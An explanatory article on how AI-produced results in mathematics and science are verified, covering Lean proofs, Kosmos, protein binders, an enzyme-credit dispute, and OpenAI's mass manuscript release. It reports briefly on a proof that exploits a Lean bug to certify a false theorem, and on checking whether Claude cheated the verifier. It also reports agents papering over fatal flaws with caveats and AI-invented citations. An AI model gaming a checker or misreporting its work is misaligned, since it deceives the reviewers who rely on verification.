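Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits on one screen. The proof is invalid, but Lean 4.33.1 displayed it as correct.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how a bug in Lean let a proof derive a contradiction. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text string. For an extremely distant position, the function's mathematical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof could use both versions to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

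The false proof used an optional command, native_decide, that tells Lean to trust the result of a compiled program, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records this trust as an additional axiom, which means the false proof's list has four axioms instead of the standard three. Comparator would reject the proof unless the user had permitted the fourth. Claude's proof of the theorem uses only the standard three, so it could not have relied on the bug. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem within about three hours and the rest within five days.

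A bug in the kernel would be more serious, and The Next Web notes that people have recently found some in Lean. Buzzard considered whether Claude might have exploited one. He had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then read the roughly 100 flagged lines himself. They only defined a shortcut for writing proofs. He considers cheating extremely unlikely, partly because the code visibly develops the mathematics that the proof needs.

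### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians complain that a certified proof may teach them nothing. Tao said people have learned almost nothing mathematically from the Riemann proof. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he compared it to strip-mining: "You get all the fruits, but then the landscape is barren afterwards."

Some question whether unreadable code counts as a proof at all. Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, which summarises interviews from before Alpöge's announcement. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compares such a proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering.

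Leo de Moura, who created Lean, replied in the same interviews that high confidence in a result is a great achievement even if nobody understands it at first. Researchers can then divide the proof into parts and study them one at a time, assuming the rest are correct because Lean's kernel has already checked them.

Certainty also makes it safer to spend time on a difficult argument. Most of the Erdős solutions that people graded in Google DeepMind's run were fundamentally flawed, so studying one closely would usually have meant working on a false argument. Hard work on an obscure step of a certified proof can still lead nowhere, but not because the theorem is false. Mathematicians can also build on the theorem at once. The mathematician Ken Ono says that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. The results that need only the classical version no longer depend on an unproved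 assumption.

Checking a proof in Lean can help people simplify it. Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields medalist, said he had small lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean and found it needed only minor corrections. According to Lean's slides, the team simplified the argument without fully understanding it. They could try a shorter route and learn at once whether it worked, and Scholze said Lean had helped them navigate a "thick jungle". The team that compressed the Riemann proof could experiment in the same way.

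In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a proof that passes Lean's check will very probably satisfy him too, but that he still has to work through it before he understands it. How much work that takes depends on why the proof is hard to follow. Daniel Litt distinguishes badly explained proofs from proofs so complicated that nobody could read them in a lifetime. If the 76,000-line version is right, the Riemann proof is more likely to be badly explained than impossibly complicated, and mathematicians with enough time could learn from it.

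## How are AI findings checked when no proof is possible?

In the experimental sciences, evidence can support a claim but not prove it, because no axioms determine what an enzyme does or whether a drug works. Scientists check such claims by rerunning the analysis, repeating the experiment and asking what else could explain the result. Cory-Wright notes that physicists often rely on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, while biologists may need laboratory tests and medical researchers may need clinical trials.

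Suppose 10% of an AI system's hypotheses are true, and an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true and 45 false ones test positive, so a hypothesis that tests positive has a 64% chance of being true. If a second laboratory repeats the experiment and also gets a positive result, the chance rises to about 97%. This assumes the laboratories make independent errors. If both used the same contaminated chemical, the second result may add almost no evidence.

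Rerunning an analysis on the same data can expose a mistake in the code or the statistics, but not a faulty experiment. Repeating the experiment can expose a fluke or a bad sample. Even a result that repeats every time may have a different cause from the one proposed, so an expert in the field has to think of other possible causes and an experiment that would distinguish between them.

### Statements from Kosmos

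Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. It launches agents that analyse the data or search the literature, collects their findings in a shared record and uses that record to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it writes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and produces three or four reports in which every statement cites code or a paper.

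Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to reproduce it with their own analysis or look for support in the literature. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
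|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements interpret the evidence, so they include the conclusions readers are most likely to want. They were also the least reliable, although there were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Seventeen of the paper's 37 authors work for the company that makes Kosmos, and the team itself chose the three reports as representative.

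Seven academic groups estimated that a full run did work that would have taken them about six months on average. Checking a report takes much less time, because a reader can go straight from a statement to its source. An interpretation is harder to check this way, because the problem may be that nobody collected the relevant evidence.

In one run, Kosmos analyzed chemical measurements from the brains of mice in an earlier experiment. Researchers had activated certain neurons in the mice, which cooled the animals to about 22 °C and protected their brains from injury. Mice that the researchers kept warm were not protected. Kosmos concluded, as the original team had, that cooled brains recycle more of their nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, the two analyses gave almost identical estimates. Both used the same data, so their agreement is good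 evidence that Kosmos did the calculations correctly but no evidence that another group of mice would respond in the same way.

Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brains were making new nucleotides from scratch. It found no strong relationship between the amounts of nucleotides and their raw materials. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, and that amount can stay the same whether the brain is making and using the chemical quickly or slowly. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the conclusion is not definitive without measurements over time. A biochemist could see this problem by reading the report, but solving it would take another experiment.

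Mistakes can also enter before the analysis starts. In a post for Anthropic, Luebbert describes asking several AI agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when her team gave them a dedicated retrieval program. Rerunning an analysis on a badly retrieved dataset would reproduce the error, so a checker has to compare the dataset with the original database.

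### A prediction that a laboratory can test

Google's AI co-scientist generates hypotheses but does not perform or analyse experiments, as Mitchener and colleagues note, so people have to test what it proposes. People also had to test the binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, that Anthropic had Claude design in 2026. Each design is a narrow hypothesis that a particular protein will stick to its target.

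A laboratory can measure how strongly a binder attaches. In the simplest case, at binder concentration c, the fraction of target molecules with a binder attached is

c / (c + K),

where K is the concentration at which half of them have one. A smaller K means a stronger binder. At a concentration of 10 units, a binder with K = 1 occupies 91% of the targets and one with K = 100 occupies 9%.

According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins Claude designed. Claude had produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, and for at least four targets they matched or exceeded the best reported binding strength. The tests showed directly whether each design bound, so nobody had to follow Claude's reasoning to check the results. But Anthropic says such laboratory tests still take weeks.

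Better designs reduce the amount of testing needed. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that, on a target called RBX1, 40% of the designs from one Claude model worked, compared with 3.7% of human entries in an earlier Adaptyv contest. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about 27 of the contest designs to find one that works, but only two or three of Claude's.

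The comparison with people may overstate Claude's performance. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* notes that Claude had access to the human entries for four of the six contests used as comparisons, although it was told not to start from existing binders. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* also points out that Anthropic reported the results itself.

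Finding a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug. A drug also has to reach its target in the body, have a useful effect there and avoid doing too much harm elsewhere. A binding test measures none of these things, so specialists have to decide which binders deserve the much longer tests that do.

### Who found the enzyme system?

Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, that Claude had discovered the system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave the AI agents five examples of these enzymes and had them search DNA databases for more.

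About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 genes for possible reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to about 20. An agent noticed short stretches of DNA repeating at regular intervals beside one of the genes. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a major gene-editing technology, has similar repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART.

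The company's scientists then tested whether the repeats do anything. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on a virus that infects bacteria and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. When they put the repeats into *E. coli*, the bacteria also produced small RNAs, so it is unlikely that the RNAs appear only during a viral infection. The team has not shown whether the enzyme is active, whether it copies these RNAs into DNA, or what the system is for. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, calls the results interesting but preliminary in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

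Days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published by The New York Times, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. In 2023, a company he had advised filed a patent that covered the enzymes and listed him as a co-inventor. He says his team also identified the associated RNAs and protein more than a year before the announcement but had not published the work.

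Anthropic agrees that the enzyme was already known. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a wider system. Mestre disputes this claim. A search of published papers could not have settled the dispute, because his evidence was in drafts, messages and conversations. But Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that his group had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew of them.

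A separate question is whether Mestre's work influenced Claude. He had used Claude throughout his research and shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes. He found it striking that Anthropic's agents turned to the same 2022 data his team had analysed. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre says he cannot show that the company took his work. He now thinks it more plausible that its scientists guided the search with more prior knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests.

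The other biologists' comments make that explanation reasonable but do not confirm it. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that Anthropic's paper has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists. Coincidence is also possible, since both groups had access to the 2022 data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work.

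Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts. Publishing them, along with records of the agents' work, would help show how closely the scientists directed the search, though it would not reveal everything the model had learned in training. Laboratory experiments may show what the enzyme does, but they could not resolve the dispute over who recognised the system first.

### Machine-learning papers and the people who knew the question

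Machine-learning researchers can test many ideas by running code, without the delays of laboratory work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this to separate the ability to run experiments from the ability to do good research. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

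One question was about the personas of language models and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike the data it started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use, additional computing credits and open access to the web.

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers without human help on the engineering. The original authors rejected both, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular-data paper 1 out of 6. Nearly all the same failures occurred when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

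In the tabular-data project, the agent tried six statistics calculated from the model's internal workings. None of them detected the change in the data well, so the agent concluded that the internal workings offered no advantage. Six failures are weak evidence that other statistics would also fail, and Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the conclusion "a huge leap". He also recognised that the proposed method matched one earlier paper and covered only a fraction of the work in another. In the personas project, David Africa objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the five main personality traits it tested and that one of its measures might be circular.

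A general reviewer could easily have missed the overlap with earlier work, or not known how much evidence the question required. The original authors had spent months on the same problems. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, and many of them review papers outside their speciality. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

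However, Claude's own reviews of its drafts raised most of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The original authors' main contribution was to identify which problems mattered most. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

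The original authors may have judged the papers too harshly, because they knew that an AI had written them and had already chosen their own approach to each question. But both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection, and Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers unambiguously poor.

Expert time was clearly the limit on this test. Each agent spent roughly $1,000 to $1,200 of its $3,000 budget, not counting the cost of running experiments. Reviewing a paper took days, so the team studied only two papers. At $100 an hour, two eight-hour days of reviewing would cost $1,600.

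### Theory in the physical sciences

Theoretical work in physics and chemistry also needs little or no laboratory time at first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes giving groups of AI agents broad topics and telling them to make correct and useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, including thermodynamics and catalysis.

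The two Purdue University researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and Lean has verified some of the results. But they do not claim that everything is correct or new. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of those who said AI saved them time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

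A valid derivation in catalysis shows only that a formula follows from assumptions about the catalyst. If those assumptions leave out a reaction that occurs on the real surface, the formula can be physically wrong even though the mathematics is correct. A chemist may notice the omission, but finding out how much it matters requires measurements. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet carried out. The physics questions in OpenProblemBench were also theoretical, so grading the answers involved no new measurements.

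### Expert time or laboratory time?

The table gives a rough judgment of which resource usually limits checking in each kind of work.

| Kind of claim | What experts do | What takes laboratory or computing time | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | Judge whether the experiments answer the question | Running code for hours or days | Expert time |
| Theory in physics or chemistry | Check assumptions, derivations and earlier work | Little, until the theory predicts a measurement | Expert time |
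| The composition of a chemical sample | Interpret the instrument readings | Making the sample and running the instruments | Laboratory time |
| Whether a designed protein binds | Choose the target and the test | Making and testing proteins for weeks | Laboratory time |
| What a newly found enzyme does | Think of alternatives and design each experiment | A series of custom experiments | Both |
| Whether a treatment helps patients | Design the trial and interpret it | Recruiting and following patients | Trial time |

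Large projects can be exceptions. Training a new frontier model takes so much computing power that researchers may have to wait for machines, and a theorist may need data from an instrument that few laboratories have.

AI can save experts time without speeding up laboratory work. eWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 interpreted raw data from two standard chemical instruments in 23 and 19 minutes, and calculated a compound's purity as 96.4%. A chemist still has to make the compound and run it through the instruments, so experiment is the main bottleneck for claims of this kind.

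Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks this is true of biology generally, because an AI system's ideas eventually have to be tested in the physical world. A laboratory can test only some of those ideas, so somebody has to choose which. Suppose 2% of an AI system's hypotheses are right and a laboratory can test 20 a month. If it chooses at random, it will test one right hypothesis every two and a half months on average. If experts can choose a group in which 20% are right, it will test four a month with the same equipment.

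To make that choice, the experts have to read many more hypotheses than the laboratory tests. Let r be the cost of reading one hypothesis and c the cost of testing one. Let p be the share of all hypotheses that are right and q the share among those the experts select. If the experts never discard a right hypothesis, selecting before testing is cheaper when

r < c(1 − p/q).

With p at 2% and q at 20%, reading is worthwhile if it costs less than 90% as much as testing. Half an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $50, so selection saves money when a test costs more than about $56. If the experts are only slightly better than chance and raise the share to 2.5%, a test has to cost more than $250. Expert selection is therefore most worthwhile when experiments are expensive and experts can predict their results well. If the test is cheap and standard, a laboratory may do better to test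 everything.

Experts' predictions can be wrong. They may favour a persuasive plan that would not work, as the researchers in *AInstein* might have done, or reject a correct idea because it conflicts with what their field believes. Testing a few randomly chosen hypotheses alongside the experts' selections would show how often experts reject correct ideas.

AI can also take over part of the selection. Claude's agents reduced more than 200,000 enzyme genes to about 20 candidates, which Anthropic says would have taken an experienced scientist weeks or months. Finkelstein thinks such systems are very good at routine searching when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and gaining useful knowledge. ART is still at that stage because its function is unknown, and its scientists have to decide which experiment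 they would learn the most from.

### What automated laboratories could change

Self-driving laboratories, in which robots run experiments that an algorithm chooses, could greatly increase the number of tests, especially when a claim specifies exactly what to measure, as with protein binding. For example, a Kosmos run on records from solar cell manufacture found that the cells' electric current fell as the vapour pressure of a solvent rose during production. A robot could test this by making cells at several controlled vapour pressures and measuring the current of each, with no specialist present for the individual tests.

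A specialist would still have to decide beforehand whether the test measures the right thing. A robot can measure precisely how strongly a protein binds, but binding strength does not show whether the protein would treat a disease. Unexpected results also need interpretation, since they may come from a new effect, a dirty sample or a badly calibrated instrument.

Elani says robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Determining an unknown enzyme's function involves many such tasks. At Anthropic's laboratory, human scientists run all the experiments, although the company is investing in ways for AI agents to operate physical equipment safely.

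More tests also produce more false positives. Suppose robots test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 2% are true, using the experiment from the start of this section. They would get about 16 true positives and 49 false ones. The robots could repeat all 65 positive tests without human help, which would leave about 13 true positives and two or three false ones if the errors are independent. If most of the 49 false positives came from a flaw in the test, they would come up positive again, and someone who understands the experiment would have to find the flaw.

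## Is unchecked AI output accumulating in science?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in a public repository, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the company called them raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that results without a Lean proof could be wrong.

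The collection is the largest and best-documented case of unchecked AI output in mathematics. Nobody outside the company had refereed it as a whole before the withdrawals described below.

### The size of the task

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model's success rate can't be calculated by dividing the 372 groups by 4,000, which gives about 9%, because a group may settle several problems or only part of one, and OpenAI left out results it considered minor. Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. This would give a referee who doubts a proof some idea of how often the model fails on similar questions.

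After three withdrawals, the repository listed 719 results, 300 of which (42%) had Lean proofs, according to The Indian Express. Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the 419 results without Lean proofs.

Based on First Proof's June meeting, refereeing one solution takes about 12.3 expert hours. At that rate, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take one person roughly 8,900 hours, or close to five working years. The true figure could be higher, because First Proof's referees had a human proof for comparison, or lower, because manuscripts in the same group may share much of their argument.

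OpenAI says the average result used as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Even if each manuscript took that much, the total would be under 2,200 hours, about a quarter of the refereeing time. Many computers can also share the work in parallel. However, the figure may leave out failed attempts. If all 4,000 problems took three hours each, the total would be 12,000 hours.

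### What readers found

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and a fix to an outdated citation among the changes. On 29 November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals and put the share with Lean proofs at 42%, although a news report may lag behind the repository.

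The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. That share includes only manuscripts in which people had found problems. It depends on how hard they had looked, so the true share with errors could be much higher.

OpenAI says it found the sign error in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI's account is right, an audit that took a day could have caught the error before publication.

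Outside readers mostly complained about the writing. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* relays mathematicians' reports of nonsensical explanations, meaningless formulas and results that others had already obtained. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the citations had improved in the manuscripts he saw.

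Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the collection, and its response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence, since AI graders sometimes reject correct proofs.

Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae reports that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. If he meant one of all 30, the share of manuscripts that had been formally checked was far lower in number theory than in the whole collection, where it was 42%. Choosing what to read also took effort. OpenAI supplied a guide of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just going through the abstracts overwhelming.

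Mathematicians did this reading because a problem interested them or a journalist asked, not because anyone had organised it. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, objects in The Indian Express to leaving researchers with "the unpaid labour of painstakingly cross-checking" a mass of proofs that may not have been written for people to read. OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results but gave no dates.

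Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Readers could then have focused on whether those theorems were stated correctly and what they meant, while the company worked on the rest. Instead, experts had to sort certified results from uncertified ones in seventeen branches of mathematics at once.

### Two more results for anyone to examine

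On 26 October OpenAI announced further results and tried different ways of releasing them. It published two manuscripts in full, one in mathematics and one in computer science.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the first as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, while Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* calls it a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture. Both can be right, because mathematicians have long known that proving local smoothing in every dimension would also prove the Kakeya conjecture. Local smoothing concerns waves, which may focus sharply at one moment but are smoother when averaged over time. The Kakeya conjecture concerns sets that contain a needle pointing in each direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it can't have a lower dimension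 than the space around it. Mathematicians had previously proved this only in spaces of up to three dimensions.

The other manuscript claims to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the problem of finding a setting of n on-off switches that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis holds that there is some fixed number s above zero such that no algorithm can always solve the problem in fewer than about 2^(sn) steps. Disproving it means showing that for every s above zero, however small, some algorithm can.

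Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis to show that other problems cannot be solved quickly. Their theorems have the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard". If the hypothesis were disproved, the theorems would remain true but would no longer show that the problems are hard. If researchers accepted a mistaken disproof, they might discard sound evidence about which algorithms are worth looking for.

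Engadget reports that OpenAI asked a group of outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to explain this result. The company says it will not seek academic credit. The experts get credit for what they write and are responsible for acknowledging the earlier work the model drew on. The credit gives them a better reason to spend weeks on someone else's proof than referees usually have.

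### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI handled its physics results differently. It gave a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known fundamental forces, to five physicists and let them decide when to release it. One of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks for proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part.

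In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the Columbia mathematician and physics critic Peter Woit quotes OpenAI's timetable, which says the model finished the written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October. The committee, led by David Gross, said it wanted to be convinced of the proof before publishing it, but OpenAI had already announced the result. The independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI on such releases called for the details to be released immediately.

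On 10 November the five physicists declared themselves satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which they withheld at first but released about a month after the original announcement, following what they called "a good deal of controversy". Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* gives their statement.

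He also disputes that the theorem is the one the prize problem asks for. Physicists can approximate the theory on a grid of points and then make the grid finer. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations converges to a limit, but it establishes little about that limit, which could be a theory whose particles do not interact at all. Similarly, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, so some selection of its terms must converge, but this alone does not show whether the limit is 0 or 1.

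The official problem statement excludes existence proofs of this type unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that this clause rules out OpenAI's proof. The committee thinks the proof satisfies the existence part, and its members include Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem statement with Edward Witten. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone", though he does not expect it to change how physicists work. Lean cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that the code is valid.

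OpenAI made two further claims, one about the theory of quarks and one about "a unified completion of the Standard Model". According to Woit, the committee's assessments of these are still highly incomplete. He argues that the second theory has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks a Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses.

Releasing everything at once lets any specialist look for mistakes, but a suitable one may not look. A committee guarantees that named people examine the work, but they may share a blind spot. OpenAI had combined the advantages of both with the unit distance proof in May, which outside mathematicians checked before the announcement. Private checking caused trouble with Yang–Mills because the claim was already public but Woit and other critics had nothing to examine for weeks.

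The Lean code also led to more unchecked writing. Woit notes that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations and posting them online.

### References that do not exist

In other subjects, the clearest sign of unchecked AI writing is the invented citation, in which a language model gives a plausible author, title and journal for a paper that does not exist. Anyone can check whether a paper exists in a few minutes, so invented citations are much easier to count than false findings.

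In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, said it had found about 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. They appeared in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 papers it scanned, or about 1%. GPTZero profits from concern about such errors, but it is easy to check whether each citation exists. Reviewers had approved all of these papers without noticing the invented citations. NeurIPS replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's research, which is true, but it does show that an author failed to check that reference.

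Output has grown too. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020. Much of that growth reflects the field's popularity and would have happened without AI. A study by Kusumegi and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, comes closer to isolating AI's effect. Researchers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, physics and computer science. On servers for biology and the social sciences, the increase was more than 50%. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because researchers who were about to become more productive may also have been quicker to adopt it.

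arXiv has already changed its rules. Its moderators check that papers are appropriate for the site but do not referee them. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed them, because AI had made such papers quick to write and moderators could not keep up. The rule exempts ordinary research papers, where a false result would do more harm.

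This evidence shows that researchers are producing more papers and that some contain references nobody checked. The claim that scientists now believe more false findings is an inference. A direct test would take random samples of papers written with and without AI, have experts check the main results, and then trace who relied on the false ones. Such a study would take a lot of expert time.

### How an unchecked result does harm

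OpenAI's sign error shows the simplest way errors can spread, since one wrong manuscript invalidated two others that relied on it. OpenAI had produced all three and could withdraw them together. If researchers at different universities had written the two dependent papers, they might not have heard about the error for years. In The Indian Express article *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at the University of Oxford, warns that inaccurate drafts are easy to produce and that errors will spread as people build on them.

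A low error rate can still cause trouble in a subject where each result depends on many others. Suppose 98% of published results are right and a new theorem uses ten of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 82%, and for a theorem that uses twenty it is about 67%.

False results can also enter the training data of later models. OpenAI released its manuscripts under an open-source licence, which makes them easy to reuse. A model that learns a false lemma may use it in a proof, and a grader trained on the same text may accept the proof. This is plausible, but how often it happens is unknown.

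An unchecked claim can also drive people away from a problem. Researchers who believe an AI system has solved it have little reason to continue, and if the solution later fails, they have lost years of work that might have produced a correct one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the October release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. Tom's Hardware also reports Bryna Kra's fear that mathematicians are becoming more secretive. Specialists who stop sharing ideas with colleagues are less likely to hear about mistakes those colleagues have found.

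### Why the damage may stay small

Human papers also contain errors, and mathematics has coped with them for centuries. If AI-written papers were wrong as often as human ones, a tenfold increase in output would produce ten times as many wrong papers but leave each paper as reliable as before. But each paper would have fewer careful readers, so errors would last longer. A human author can also usually answer questions about a doubtful step, whereas there may be nobody to ask when a model has written the proof.

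People check important results quickly, as they did with the Riemann proof, and any flaw in the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would interest everyone whose work assumes the hypothesis. Manuscripts that few people care about, like the 23 that Buzzard passed over, are likely to stay unchecked. A false result does no harm while nobody uses it, but AI search tools are good at finding forgotten papers, as GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems showed. The same tools could find a false lemma in an unread manuscript and use it in a new proof.

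Up to 300 of OpenAI's theorems have Lean proofs, so they are also safe to use once someone has confirmed that their formal statements are correct. The accompanying manuscripts still need checking, as the Navier–Stokes mismatch showed.

Some mathematicians also see the release as a great gain despite its faults. Michael Douglas of Harvard, who sits on the Yang–Mills committee, said it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

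### Asking companies and authors to do more

Mathematicians had objected to OpenAI's conduct before the October release. Infobae reports that more than 8,000 people signed a joint statement after the Navier–Stokes announcement, complaining that the company had left no time for adequate writing or citing earlier work. WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) describes an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, criticising the use of solved open problems as a benchmark for AI.

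OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. They formed an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Three of its nine members, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, hold the Fields Medal. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Hairer says that they have signed nothing that restricts their public statements, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements.

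The group's recommendations appeared a week before the 722 manuscripts. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The group fears a two-tier system in which the companies advance faster than everyone else. The document also restates the old rule that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. More than 600 people had answered the group's survey, and a clear plurality of them supported the recommendations.

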